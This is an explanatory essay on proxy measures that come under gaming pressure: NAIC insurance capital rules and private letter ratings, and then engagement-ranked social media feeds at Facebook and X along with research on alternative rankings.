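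This change removed the incentive behind both shopping and catering, because the regulator chose the modeller and paid for the estimates, and the issuer had no say. PIMCO and BlackRock also invest in such securities, but Becker and colleagues looked for signs that this had influenced the firms' estimates and found nothing unusual.

The problem was that the NAIC's new formula required capital roughly equal to the part of the expected loss that an insurer had not yet written down. If PIMCO expected a security to lose 12% of its face value and the insurer already carried it at 90% of face value, the insurer had absorbed 10 points of the loss and needed capital for roughly the remaining 2. After the crash, most insurers had already marked their mortgage securities down by about as much as the modellers expected them to lose, so the requirement for a typical security fell to approximately zero.

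Insurers hold capital to cover unexpected losses. An insurer that has written a bond down to its expected value has no protection against a worse-than-average year, and mortgage securities are especially likely to do badly at the same time. Becker and colleagues calculate that, compared with the old ratings-based rules, the new system had reduced required capital by over $18 billion by 2010. In 2015 insurers needed about 92% less capital for their mortgage securities than under the old rules.

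Insurers responded to the new measure much as they had to the old one. They became less likely to sell mortgage securities after a downgrade but kept selling other downgraded bonds. The below-investment-grade share of their rated mortgage securities rose from 22% in 2009 to 34% in 2015, while the share for their other holdings stayed at about 5%. Thresholds still affected sales under the new rules, which sorted securities into six risk classes. Life insurers were between 1.2 and 6.3 percentage points more likely to sell a security just on the costlier side of a boundary than one just on the cheaper side.

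The NAIC's decision can be defended, because a sixfold rise in capital charges could have forced many insurers to sell the same securities at once, at prices that would have hurt them and their policyholders. Becker and colleagues take this argument seriously but observe that it cannot justify extending the relief to securities that insurers had not yet bought. The insurers that gained were larger, and more often life insurers, than those that didn't. This pattern would be expected if the industry had influenced the rule, but it falls well short of proof. Regulatory capture and proxy capture are hard to tell apart here, because a regulator could have chosen the same formula under industry pressure or out of concern about a fire sale.

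The replacement also covered only mortgage securities. American insurers' capital requirements for corporate bonds and most other debt still depended on ratings that issuers paid for. These later included private letter ratings, which the wider market does not see.

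## Private credit ratings after the 2021 American insurance rule

In 2021 American insurance regulators replaced their rating-based capital rule for most bonds with a much finer one. The old rule had put bonds into such broad classes that a life insurer could earn more, without holding more capital, by buying the riskiest bonds in each class. The new rule removed most of that advantage. The insurers that lost most from the change then moved further into bonds with *private letter ratings*, which the rating firm shows only to the paying party and a few others. These ratings seem too high on average, though researchers disagree about by how much, and the rating firms dispute the finding.

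### From a rating to a capital requirement

A life insurer collects premiums now for payments it may owe decades later, and invests the money mostly in bonds. State regulators require it to hold capital, a cushion of assets beyond what it owes its policyholders, in case some of the bonds default. Regulators want the cushion to match the risk of default, and they use the bonds' credit ratings as a proxy for that risk.

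Under the rule, as described in *Giving Life to Private (Rated) Credit* (Gschossmann, Li and colleagues, 2026), the insurer multiplies each bond's value by a percentage charge, and a later step lowers the total for diversified portfolios. The charge follows mechanically from the bond's rating, so the insurer has no say over it. The NAIC's Securities Valuation Office analyses some bonds itself, but for more than 90% of insurers' bonds by value it relies on an approved firm's rating.

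Before 2021 there were only six classes. The top class ran from AAA down to A−, and every bond in it carried a charge of 0.39%. An insurer therefore needed the same $390,000 of capital for $100 million of AAA bonds or A− bonds, although the A− bonds were riskier and usually paid more. Becker and Ivashina showed in 2015 that life insurers favoured the higher-yielding bonds within each class. Figures in *Market Knows Best* (Drexler and Polacek, 2026) suggest how much this was worth. Among the publicly rated bonds insurers bought from 2020 to 2025, BBB− bonds paid 0.9 percentage points more than BBB+ bonds, or $900,000 more a year on $100 million, though both had the same charge under the old rule.

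The NAIC replaced the six classes with twenty, and the new charges took effect at the end of 2021. The charge on A− bonds rose to 1.02%, so an insurer holding $100 million of them needed $1.02 million of capital, $630,000 more than before. The charge on AAA bonds fell to 0.16%. The old rule had required the same capital for both ratings, but $100 million of A− bonds now required $860,000 more than the same amount of AAA bonds.

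| Rating | Capital for $100 million, old rule | Capital for $100 million, new rule |
|---|---|---|
| AAA | $0.39 million | $0.16 million |
| A− | $0.39 million | $1.02 million |
| BBB− | $1.26 million | $2.17 million |
| BB+ | $4.46 million | $3.15 million |
| BB− | $4.46 million | $6.02 million |

The finer scale also meant that an inflated rating could save an insurer capital at almost every notch, rather than only at a few boundaries. Under the old rule, an insurer saved nothing if a rater marked an A− bond up to AA, because both were in the top class. But the saving shrank at the boundary of *investment grade*. Marking a bond up from BB+ to BBB−, the lowest investment-grade rating, used to save $3.2 million per $100 million and now saves just under $1 million.

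The NAIC left one thing alone. A private letter rating from an approved firm still counted for exactly as much as a public one.

### The move into private ratings

Private letter ratings suit bonds and loans that only a handful of investors hold, and users say they need these ratings to keep sensitive information confidential. Three smaller firms, KBRA (formerly Kroll Bond Rating Agency), Morningstar DBRS and Egan-Jones, dominate the business, while Moody's, S&P and Fitch play a much smaller part than they do in public ratings. American life insurers' holdings of privately rated assets rose from $46 billion in 2018 to $481 billion in 2025, or from 1.5% to about 12% of their bond portfolios, according to a Columbia Business School study reported in Institutional Investor.

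To test whether the new rule contributed, Gschossmann and colleagues compared insurers that it affected to different degrees. They calculated the difference between the old and new charges on the bonds each insurer held at the end of 2020. The average insurer's charge rose by 0.154 percentage points of its bond portfolio. The increase was much larger for insurers that held many bonds at the bottom of each class, while a few insurers' charges fell. An insurer whose charge rose by one standard deviation more (0.162 points) later held an extra 0.77% of its bonds in privately rated securities. That is a large response, since the average insurer held only 1.57% of its bonds in such securities before the rule. The response was almost four times as strong among insurers with little spare capital as among the rest, which is consistent with them trying to economise on capital.

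Insurers might instead have bought private debt for the extra return on hard-to-sell assets. If so, they should also have bought more privately placed bonds with public ratings. Gschossmann and colleagues found no statistically significant increase in those purchases, but their estimate is too imprecise to rule out a moderate one.

Drexler and Polacek, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, ran a similar test but started from insurers' holdings at the end of 2017, the year in which the NAIC disclosed the planned charges. Among insurers with more than $1 billion of assets, those facing larger increases already held more privately rated bonds in 2018, three years before the rule took effect. The difference peaked in 2021 and had disappeared by 2025. Gschossmann and colleagues have no data from before the end of 2020, so they would have missed this early response. They find that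 the effect was still growing at the end of 2024. The two studies use different starting portfolios and give small insurers different weight, which may explain some of the disagreement.

Drexler and Polacek suggest that the effect faded because the NAIC began to demand more disclosure and gained the power to contest ratings. But total holdings of privately rated bonds kept growing, so if harder-hit insurers no longer stand out, the others must have been catching up. The fading is therefore weak evidence that the problem went away.

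The rule also explains only a modest part of the boom. Gschossmann and colleagues estimate that by the end of 2024 it had created about $33 billion of extra demand for privately placed bonds with private ratings, or 8% of all the privately rated bonds that life insurers held. The effect on publicly placed bonds with private ratings was similar in size, so the full share might be nearly twice that. In Drexler and Polacek's data, insurers owned by private equity firms held about four to five percentage points more of their total assets in privately rated investments than otherwise similar insurers did. KBRA (2026) objects that the evidence falls well short of supporting the broader charge that such owners categorically use insurers as vehicles for risky private credit. Massachusetts Mutual, a traditional insurer, also uses private ratings, for 24% of its rated credit portfolio, and points to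 more than five decades of good results in private credit.

### Testing the ratings for inflation

None of this would matter much if private ratings were as accurate as public ones. A simple comparison of the two cannot show whether they are, because borrowers with private ratings tend to be riskier to begin with.

Gschossmann and colleagues compared privately and publicly rated bonds of the same firm in the same year, adjusting for features such as collateral and maturity. The privately rated bonds had capital charges 1.94 percentage points lower on average. Bonds with lower grades, which carry much larger charges, probably widen that average gap. In a separate estimate for bonds with private ratings of A− or better, the gap was about 1.02 points. On that estimate, a privately rated A− bond, which carries a charge of 1.02%, should carry one of about 2.04%. That is close to the charge for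 BBB−, three notches lower.

A firm's privately rated bond might be safer for some reason that the adjustments miss, in which case buyers should accept a lower yield on it. Gschossmann and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in yield between the two kinds of bond from the same firm, and they take this as support for rating inflation. The test is weaker than it looks because privately rated bonds are harder to sell and buyers want compensation for that, so a safer but less liquid bond could have much the same yield.

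Drexler and Polacek tried to separate default risk from illiquidity. They first compared privately and publicly rated bonds with the same grade and similar features at the time insurers bought them. The privately rated bonds paid 1.26 percentage points more, about the difference between public A− and BBB− bonds. If rating inflation explained the whole gap, private ratings would be three notches too high.

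They then compared default rates, counting a bond as defaulted once an insurer reported it in the lowest regulatory class, which means a rating of CC or worse. Privately rated bonds were 0.5 percentage points more likely to default than comparable bonds with the same public rating, equivalent to about one notch of rating inflation. For bonds rated BBB+ or better, the gap was 1.3 points, or three notches. They found no difference below BBB+.

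These results rest on few defaults. Of the investment-grade bonds that insurers bought between 2020 and 2024, 0.88% of the privately rated ones defaulted (34 bonds), compared with 0.17% of the publicly rated ones (53 bonds). The gap for the full sample is significant only at the 10% level. But among investment-grade bonds, the default rate was about five times as high for the privately rated ones, and actual defaults are better evidence on this point than any comparison of yields.

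Drexler and Polacek measured illiquidity using the prices at which insurers sold bonds. After adjusting for the price the insurer had originally paid, yields in these sales were about 11 basis points higher on privately rated bonds, and another 36 higher if the insurer sold its entire holding of a bond, for a total of 47. Yields on public BBB and BBB− bonds suggest that one notch of extra default risk adds about 57 basis points, so illiquidity and default risk together account for roughly 104 of the 126 basis points.

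The illiquidity part is not rating inflation, because a rating is supposed to predict only default. The figure of 47 is rough, since it assumes that insurers sell everything they hold and the 11 points within it are not statistically distinguishable from zero. The sales in the data may understate the problem, though, because insurers that need cash usually sell their most liquid bonds first. Some of the illiquidity may come from the private rating itself, since a buyer who can't see or doesn't trust it will offer less.

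Bond buyers seem to have recognized the extra risk of privately rated bonds. Once Drexler and Polacek controlled for a bond's yield, a private rating no longer helped to predict default. The insurers were being paid for the additional risk, but the rating was still taken at face value in setting their capital requirements. By contrast, CDO investors before 2008 accepted lower yields in return for a second rating that turned out to be worth little. In the insurers' case, the proxy could fail even though the people trading on it knew roughly what it was worth.

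KBRA and Morningstar deny that private ratings are more lenient. Both told The Royal Gazette, in *Ratings understate private-credit investment risk, study finds*, that they apply the same standards and methods to public and private ratings, and that both kinds have a good record. Insurers' filings generally don't identify the firm behind each private rating, so studies based on them could be averaging careful raters with lenient ones. This is a fair defence of an individual firm but a weaker defence of the capital rule, because the rule treats every approved firm's grade alike.

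### How much of the rule's benefit was lost

The inflated ratings make the 2021 rule look more successful than it was. Between 2020 and 2024, the half of insurers that the rule hit harder cut the average charge on their bonds by 11.5 basis points, with both years measured on the new scale. When Gschossmann and colleagues raised the charges on privately rated bonds to correct for their estimate of the inflation, the cut shrank to about 6 basis points. Roughly half of the apparent fall in risk therefore came from a change in who graded the bonds.

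The estimate of one half is closer to the top of the plausible range than to the middle. In regressions that compare insurers by how hard the rule hit them, the correction removed between 27% and 54% of the effect, depending on the correction method. The remaining effect was no longer statistically significant, but the uncorrected effect had been only borderline significant. All of these corrections also depend on the same-firm comparison, which has the weakness described above.

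The rule does seem to have worked on publicly rated bonds. A 2024 study by Weinlich, cited by Gschossmann and colleagues, found that insurers became less inclined to pick the highest-yielding public bonds in each class. In terms of the bonus model in the first section, regulators made one kind of gaming less effective, and insurers shifted part of their effort to another kind that the finer scale did not address.

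Having investors pay for ratings does not by itself prevent inflated ratings. According to Drexler and Polacek, investors pay for private letter ratings, and these are still inflated. The stricter investor-paid ratings of the 1970s served investors who wanted help deciding what to buy, whereas a life insurer can judge the risk from the yield and needs the rating to satisfy its regulator.

### The Columbia estimate and KBRA's reply

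The study that drew the most attention was *Rating Without Market Discipline* (2026), by Xuelin Li, Sangmin Oh and Giacomo Ricciardi at Columbia Business School. They studied impairments, the losses an insurer records when it no longer expects to recover the full value of a bond. Privately rated bonds were about twice as likely to become impaired as publicly rated bonds with the same grade, a gap equal to two or three rating notches. Yet raters downgraded the privately rated bonds less often. They calculate that life insurers would need about $4.5 billion more capital if private ratings matched the bonds' performance.

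KBRA published a detailed reply in June 2026. Cox, Giacone and Halverstadt (2026) point out that an impairment is an accounting decision that can come before a default or without one, and that the study counts a one-dollar impairment the same as a multimillion-dollar one. They also object that the study reached the capital figure by inferring a gap of two notches or more from a small number of impairments and then applying a two-notch downgrade to every privately rated bond. Its strongest results, however, concern bonds below investment grade, which make up only about a tenth of the private portfolio. Morningstar called the paper's conclusions "severely flawed".

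The objection about impairments has some merit, but Drexler and Polacek still find a gap using a measure much closer to default, which partly answers it. However, they find inflation only among the safer bonds, whereas the Columbia results are strongest below investment grade. Either pattern could be partly chance, because there are so few defaults and impairments. If Drexler and Polacek are right about the safer bonds, though, KBRA cannot dismiss the problem as one confined to a tenth of the portfolio.

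KBRA's argument about the size of the capital effect is better supported. Cox and colleagues estimate the effect at about $4 billion, or 0.5% of the industry's total capital, which would lower the industry's ratio of capital to the regulatory minimum from 868% to 830%. Gschossmann and colleagues estimate $7.3 to $8.1 billion, which is still only about 1% of total capital. Neither estimate is evidence that American life insurers in general are close to failing.

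Some insurers are much more exposed than the industry average, however. At the end of 2024 six insurers had private ratings on more than half of their bonds, against about a tenth for the industry, so any ratings inflation would affect them about five times as much. The losses so far also come from fairly benign years, and a recession would test the ratings much harder. An insurer that had to sell bonds in a recession would also suffer from their illiquidity, which the capital charge for default does not cover.

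### A withdrawn study and new powers

The NAIC published its own study in June 2024, before any of these papers appeared. It covered 109 securities that NAIC staff had graded and that later received a private rating. The private rating was on average three notches higher than the staff's grade, and the gap was larger for smaller rating firms. The industry objected, and in May 2025 the NAIC withdrew the study "to undergo further editorial work". It had not published an update by June 2026.

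KBRA stresses that the 109 securities came from a total of 8,152. It also complains that Fitch used the figures to promote itself to insurers while trying to enter the private credit market, so the dispute was partly between competitors. How the sample was selected is a more serious problem than its size. An insurer that was happy with the NAIC's own grade had little reason to pay for another, so the 109 probably include many bonds that the NAIC's staff had graded unusually strictly. The average gap for all private ratings is therefore likely to be smaller than three notches. But rating shopping would produce the same pattern in those 109 cases, and expanding the study would have been more useful than withdrawing it.

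Regulators have tightened the rules on private ratings. Insurers first had to prove that a private rating existed. From 2022 they also had to supply a report from the rating firm explaining its rating, although the NAIC did not enforce this until 2024. A bond without a report can be treated as a CCC bond, with a capital charge of 23.8%. For $100 million of A− bonds, this would raise the capital requirement from $1.02 million to $23.8 million.

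Since January 2026, state regulators and NAIC staff have been able to challenge a rating they do not consider a reasonable assessment of the risk. They may compare the bond with similar ones that other firms have rated, apply their own analysis, or check whether its yield is out of line with its grade. The yield check looks promising because yields predicted defaults better than private ratings did in Drexler and Polacek's data. But it will also flag bonds that are only hard to sell, so a regulator who relied on it alone would sometimes challenge an accurate rating.

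Challenging ratings one bond at a time is slow when a few firms produce thousands of them. In 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked Egan-Jones about its methods and staffing, citing reports that about 20 analysts had graded more than 3,000 private credit investments. The NAIC has also proposed vetting the rating firms themselves and possibly barring those with persistent problems. As of June 2026 it was still inviting questions and comments from the industry on the proposal.

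Warren asked the NAIC a wider set of questions in September 2026, after insurers under federal investigation disclosed that they had failed to label more than $20 billion of loans as affiliated. That case concerned disclosure rather than ratings. The NAIC replied that its system was adapting as it should and needed no added federal guardrails, and it cited its power to challenge private ratings (Claims Journal, *Insurance Regulators Defend State-Led Model in Reply to Warren*, 2026). Marc Rowan, who runs the investment firm Apollo, warned that states may be tempted to loosen their rules to attract insurers. A state that did so would be acting much like a rating agency that eases its standards to win a deal.

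Other parts of the capital rules are also under pressure. St. Clair (2026) reported in October, in *NAIC proposal hints at wider scrutiny of insurer investments*, that life insurers are resisting a proposed change to the capital charges for asset-backed securities. Another concern is the rated note feeder, a vehicle that invests in a private credit fund and issues rated notes to insurers, so that a stake in the fund can count as a bond. Moody's warned the same month that these vehicles save insurers capital but carry untested credit risk (Rosanes, 2026, *Life insurers’ fastest-growing private credit vehicle draws NAIC scrutiny*).

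## Social media feeds ranked by engagement

Social media companies use *engagement* as a proxy, meaning countable actions such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and time spent watching. *Engagement ranking* orders posts by the predicted chance that a user will take those actions. This proxy is under much more optimisation pressure than a bond rating, which an agency may leave unchanged for years, because a social media company scores posts afresh whenever someone opens its app and learns from what that person does next. The companies describe their goal as a feed that people find worth their time, but people often react to posts they would rather not have seen, and publishers and politicians have learned to write more of them.

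### From predictions to an ordered feed

A feed starts from a pool of candidate posts, mostly from accounts the user follows, though many platforms add posts from strangers. For each post, a statistical model trained on past behaviour estimates the chance that this user will take each of several actions. The company multiplies each chance by a weight, adds up the results and puts the highest scores at the top:

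score = (weight of a like × chance of a like) + (weight of a reply × chance of a reply) + …

In April 2023, Twitter (now X) predicted ten kinds of engagement, including retweets, replies and staying on a tweet for at least two minutes, according to *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025).

Platforms that sell advertising have a reason to measure engagement, because people who visit more often and stay longer see more advertisements. Facebook made nearly all of its $86 billion revenue in 2020 by selling users' attention to advertisers, as Hagey and Horwitz reported in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a Wall Street Journal article based on internal documents. The company can also measure engagement immediately from data it already holds, whereas it has to ask people whether they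 were glad to have read something. Inferring what people want from what they do also has support in economics. Economists usually trust what people choose (their *revealed preferences*) over what they say they want (their *stated preferences*).

The weights can determine which post ranks higher. Suppose a user has a 20% chance of liking a cousin's holiday photo and a 1% chance of giving it a "love" emoji. The same user has a 4% chance of liking a post attacking a politician and an 8% chance of giving it an "angry" emoji. If every action has a weight of 1, the photo scores 0.20 + 0.01 = 0.21 and the political post scores 0.04 + 0.08 = 0.12. Under Facebook's documented 2018 weights of 1 for a like and 5 for an emoji reaction, the photo scores 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25 and the political post scores 0.04 + 0.40 = 0.44, so the political post ranks higher.

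Facebook also gave a substantial comment 30 points, and it later cut the "angry" reaction to 1.5 points and then to zero. The table adds a 0.5% chance of a substantial comment on the photo and a 2% chance on the political post. It keeps "love" at 5 points in the later rows.

| Weights in the score | Holiday photo | Political post |
|---|---|---|
| Like 1, any emoji 1 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Like 1, any emoji 5 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
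| Like 1, "love" 5, "angry" 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Like 1, any emoji 5, comment 30 | 0.40 | 1.04 |
| Like 1, "love" 5, "angry" 0, comment 30 | 0.40 | 0.64 |

If the score counts only likes and emoji reactions, cutting the weight of "angry" to 1.5 is enough to put the photo back on top. Once comments are added with a weight of 30, the political post ranks first even with "angry" at zero, because angry people also argue in the comments.

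### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In the early 2010s Facebook's proxy favoured likes and clicks, which brought a lot of clickbait, and the company responded by promoting professional news media, according to *How Facebook Fills the Feed*. In January 2018 it changed its proxy again, reorganising its News Feed around a measure called "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Chief executive Mark Zuckerberg said the aim was to strengthen ties between users and improve their well-being, since research suggested that passively watching videos was worse for people than talking to friends. He expected time spent on Facebook to fall.

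The company also had a less public motive. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and staff feared that people would eventually leave. If the real goal was to revive activity, the new measure was a fairly good proxy for it. Kerr's point about hypocrisy applies here, though the documents suggest that many people at Facebook sincerely held both aims.

Staff settled the weights in little over a month, according to *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, Metz's CNN report on documents disclosed by the whistleblower Frances Haugen. They surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which interactions they found meaningful. They also looked at experiments in which some posts received extra likes or comments, and estimated how many more posts people would write as a result, so the weights partly reflected what kept people posting.

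The weights did not match the survey results very well. Respondents said that whom they interacted with mattered more to them than the kind of interaction. Facebook multiplied the points by a closeness factor, such as 0.3 for strangers, but a stranger's substantial comment still earned nine points after this adjustment, while a like earned one point before it. Many respondents also put a low value on having their posts reshared, yet a reshare with enough added text earned 30 points.

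The change worked by most of the measures Facebook watched. It slowed the fall in comments, and the number of daily users mostly rose in tests. Users also found posts from close friends more meaningful than those from distant acquaintances. But when data scientists repeatedly surveyed users in the summer of 2018, many said the quality of their feeds had declined. Survey answers are also an imperfect measure of the goal, but they are closer to it than comment counts are.

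In the autumn of 2018 Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that the most divisive material was spreading furthest. A BuzzFeed post titled "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of ..." had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them arguments about race, while posts on self-care and animals struggled. Peretti wrote that BuzzFeed's staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". BuzzFeed had lost 13% of its traffic in the first half of the year, so it had an interest in blaming the ranking. In November, however, a Facebook researcher found that negative comments brought more clicks to BuzzFeed links, and saw the same problem at 13 other popular publishers and sites.

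Political parties adapted as well. Facebook researchers wrote in April 2019 that one Polish party's social media team estimated its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of the change. Spanish parties told the researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement, and some European parties said they had shifted policy positions to do better on the platform. These are the parties' own accounts, and a party has reason to blame Facebook for a nasty campaign. Hagey and Horwitz also cite an outside firm's finding that insults and threats on Spanish political pages rose by 43% over 15 months. That is weak evidence about the ranking's effect, because the period began with the clashes over Catalan independence in 2017.

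Facebook's integrity team, which worked on content quality, proposed several repairs. One was to remove "downstream MSI", a boost for posts that the model predicted would keep drawing comments or shares as they were reshared. In early tests, reducing the boost for civic and health information helped curb false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. When Anna Stepanov, who led the work, proposed going further, Zuckerberg was open to a test but unwilling to launch the change if it much reduced MSI, a measure originally introduced to serve well-being.

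In *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, Merril and Oremus (2021) reported for the Washington Post that Facebook had treated all emoji reactions, including "angry", as worth five likes since 2017. By 2020 staff had cut "angry" to 1.5 points, and that September they announced that it would fall to zero around 1 October. According to one document, they asked the communications team whether 0 or 0.5 would be easier to defend in public. After the cut to zero, company data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and that their activity did not fall, according to Nieman Lab (2021).

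The Cato Institute, an American libertarian think tank, objected that people used "love" 25 to 30 times as often as "angry", so love had far more influence on the feed. This fairly corrects the impression that anger was the main driver of Facebook's feed, but it reveals little about how posts ranked against each other. The order of two posts depends on which reactions each one attracts, so a rare reaction concentrated on certain posts can determine where those posts rank.

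Facebook disputed the wider story. Its spokespeople told journalists that MSI was not a major change, since the ranking had always considered likes, comments and shares, and that the company had tested several versions before the launch. They also pointed out that American partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. Lars Backstrom, a vice-president of engineering, said that people will exploit any optimisation in some way, and that the integrity team existed to find and limit this. In *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*, Nick Clegg (2021) accused the newspaper of "deliberate mischaracterizations" of the company's motives. He argued in a Platformer interview, *Nick Clegg tries to reset the conversation*, that advertisers dislike appearing beside incendiary material and that some had boycotted Facebook over hate speech. Pressure from advertisers gives the company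 a reason to remove the worst posts, but much less reason to worry about a feed that is only more quarrelsome than its users would like.

### What engagement ranking selects

Facebook's documents cannot show how much of the anger came from the ranking and how much from the people users chose to follow. Milli and colleagues separated these two effects on Twitter in February 2023. For each of 806 American users, they collected the top ten tweets from the engagement-ranked timeline and the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then answered questions about all the tweets in random order.

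The ranked timeline contained more anger than the chronological one, by 0.47 standard deviations. It was also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, by 0.24 standard deviations each. Of the political tweets, 62% expressed anger in the ranked timeline, compared with 52% in the chronological one. Users felt somewhat worse about their political opponents after reading the ranked tweets, by 0.17 standard deviations.

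Milli and colleagues also asked users whether they wanted to see tweets like these. Overall, users slightly preferred the ranked tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they rated the ranked political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the chronological ones. Twitter's own randomised tests had found that the ranked timeline kept people on the platform longer. For politics at least, ranking therefore increased the proxy, time on the platform, while showing users tweets they said they wanted less. The study covered only two weeks, and its sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users in general.

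Some of this may have had little to do with predicted engagement. In *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the same data by account, using a politically balanced subset of 376 users. The account of Elon Musk, who had bought Twitter a few months earlier, appeared in 94 of these users' chronological timelines and 179 of their ranked ones. Accounts that posted more agitating content gained reach, as did accounts that Musk replied to or retweeted. Right-leaning accounts gained more than left-leaning ones, but that difference disappeared after adjustment for posting style, verification and Musk's attention. These are correlations, and it is hard to say how much of the extra anger would have remained under a less prominent owner.

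A later study compared the feed with users' stated values. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, surveyed 715 American users of X in autumn 2024 on 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and security, and used a language model to label the values in their feeds. They correlated each user's ranking of the values with the feed's, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. The correlation was 0.30 for posts from the accounts people followed, but −0.15 for the values that the ranking amplified. The mismatch was much larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the figure for Republicans was slightly positive.

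Epstein and colleagues suggest that replies are responsible. People mostly liked and reposted material that matched their values, but they replied to a good deal that didn't, and X had weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. At that maximum, a 1% chance of an irritated reply counts as much as a 27% chance of a like. The mechanism is plausible, but the evidence for it is rather thin. The study was observational, and replies made up only 6.8% of users' engagement. The analysis of users' own behaviour covered 961 actions by 149 people, so it probably included only about 65 replies.

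X seems to have reached a similar diagnosis. Nikita Bier, its former head of product, confirmed that the ranking had once favoured replies, and said that angry replies had been the largest cause of people seeing "ragebait". According to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), Bier said the company had since multiplied the weight on predicted replies by 15 for friends' posts, which by his own account cut ragebait roughly tenfold. This resembles Facebook's closeness multipliers, but the factor is much larger.

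Researchers outside a platform normally can't see or control the ranking they are studying. William Brady of Northwestern University and colleagues avoided this problem by using Bluesky, a smaller network that lets anyone build a feed. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* describes how they randomly assigned 2,000 American users to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election. One feed was chronological, another imitated the engagement ranking of the big platforms, and the third reduced the influence of extreme users, partly by ranking very frequent posters lower.

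Compared with the chronological feed, the engagement feed contained about 37% more moral outrage and political content before the election and nearly 80% more after it. People who used it came to see their network as more hostile to the other party, but they did not post, like or share significantly differently. The third feed contained less toxic and outraged content than the engagement feed, and after the election its users reported enjoying Bluesky more.

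Kellogg Insight's *Can we take the doom out of scrolling* describes the third feed as giving users a more equal voice without judging content. According to the university's description, the feed also made toxic posts less likely and constructive ones more likely, so the benefit can't be attributed solely to reducing extreme users' reach. Bluesky's users also lean left, which limits how far the result applies to other platforms.

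### Whether the feed changes people's politics

A feed can contain more anger without making people angrier in any lasting way. The largest experiments, which academics ran with the cooperation of Facebook's owner, Meta, found no such lasting effect. They gave some users chronological feeds for three months around the 2020 American election. The samples included about 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram (Princeton SPIA, 2023).

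People on the chronological feed used the platforms much less. On Facebook, they spent 37% more time each day than the average American user, while the comparison group spent 73% more, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *First Findings from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Election Study Released*. But their political knowledge, views on issues and feelings about the other party did not change significantly, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues reported in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (2023). Another experiment from the same project cut people's exposure to untrustworthy sources by about 70% and also found no measurable effects, according to *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (2026).

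These results count against the stronger claims about algorithms and polarisation. One reason for caution is that turning off a ranking may not undo its earlier effects. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to a ranked or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching from the chronological feed to the ranked one moved users' opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Switching the other way had no comparable effect.

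The likely explanation is that the ranked feed led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was turned off. Gauthier and colleagues found no effect on partisanship or on hostility between the parties in either direction. Their result also comes from the quarter of users who had already chosen a chronological feed, and these users may be unusual.

A more important limitation for proxy capture is that all of these experiments changed the feeds of only a few thousand people, so publishers and parties had no reason to post anything different. The gaming that Facebook's staff described in 2018 was done by the people who write the posts, so an experiment on readers can't detect it. Facebook's change had no control group because it reached everybody at about the same time.

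### Changing what the feed rewards

One remedy is to survey users about whether they want to see individual posts, train a model to predict their answers and add the prediction to the score. At a workshop described by Milli and colleagues, experts from seven large platforms agreed that many companies already do this and that it can bring users back more often. The main practical problem is that few people answer surveys, so companies have far less data on stated preferences than on clicks. Under the bonus model in the first section, surveys are probably a better-aligned measure, because a publisher who can provoke a reply with an insult will find it harder to make the reader say afterwards that the post was worth seeing.

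Milli and colleagues simulated a feed ranked by stated preferences, reordering each user's roughly twenty tweets by whether the user said they wanted to see more like them. This feed was less angry, partisan and hostile than Twitter's ranking. But nearly all of the reduction in partisanship came from showing fewer tweets from the other political side. The feed also showed less hostility towards the user's own side but about as much towards opponents. Ranking by stated preferences could therefore strengthen echo chambers, in which people mostly see views they already hold.

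The simulation had very few tweets to choose from, and engagement ranking had picked about half of them, so polite tweets from the other side may have been scarce. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, they avoided most of the problem. Epstein has raised a similar worry about feeds built on users' chosen values, warning that they could produce "value echo chambers". These feeds would greatly change what users see, because their order is uncorrelated with that of the engagement feed, according to *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025).

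Another approach, often called *bridging*, favours posts that people on both sides would approve of. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to test five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X, with 9,386 people for up to six months around the 2024 election. Taken together, the rankings narrowed the gap between how warmly people felt about their own party and the other one by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. This effect is small, but it equals about two and a half years of the gap's long-run growth in America. Changing a whole platform could have a larger effect, since the extension worked only on desktop computers and could not alter what people chose to post.

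The results for bridging are weaker. One ranking replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would find valuable, but its individual effect on polarisation was not statistically significant. The two rankings with significant individual effects were one that promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic ones, and one that inserted news from a balanced set of sources. *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized*, which reports a separate University of Copenhagen experiment, found that bridging brought liberals and conservatives closer together only in some cases. Demoting hostility may be more reliable. *Algorithms Can Pull Us Apart* reports that a Stanford-led team also reduced ill feeling between the parties by reranking hostile political posts on X for 1,256 people.

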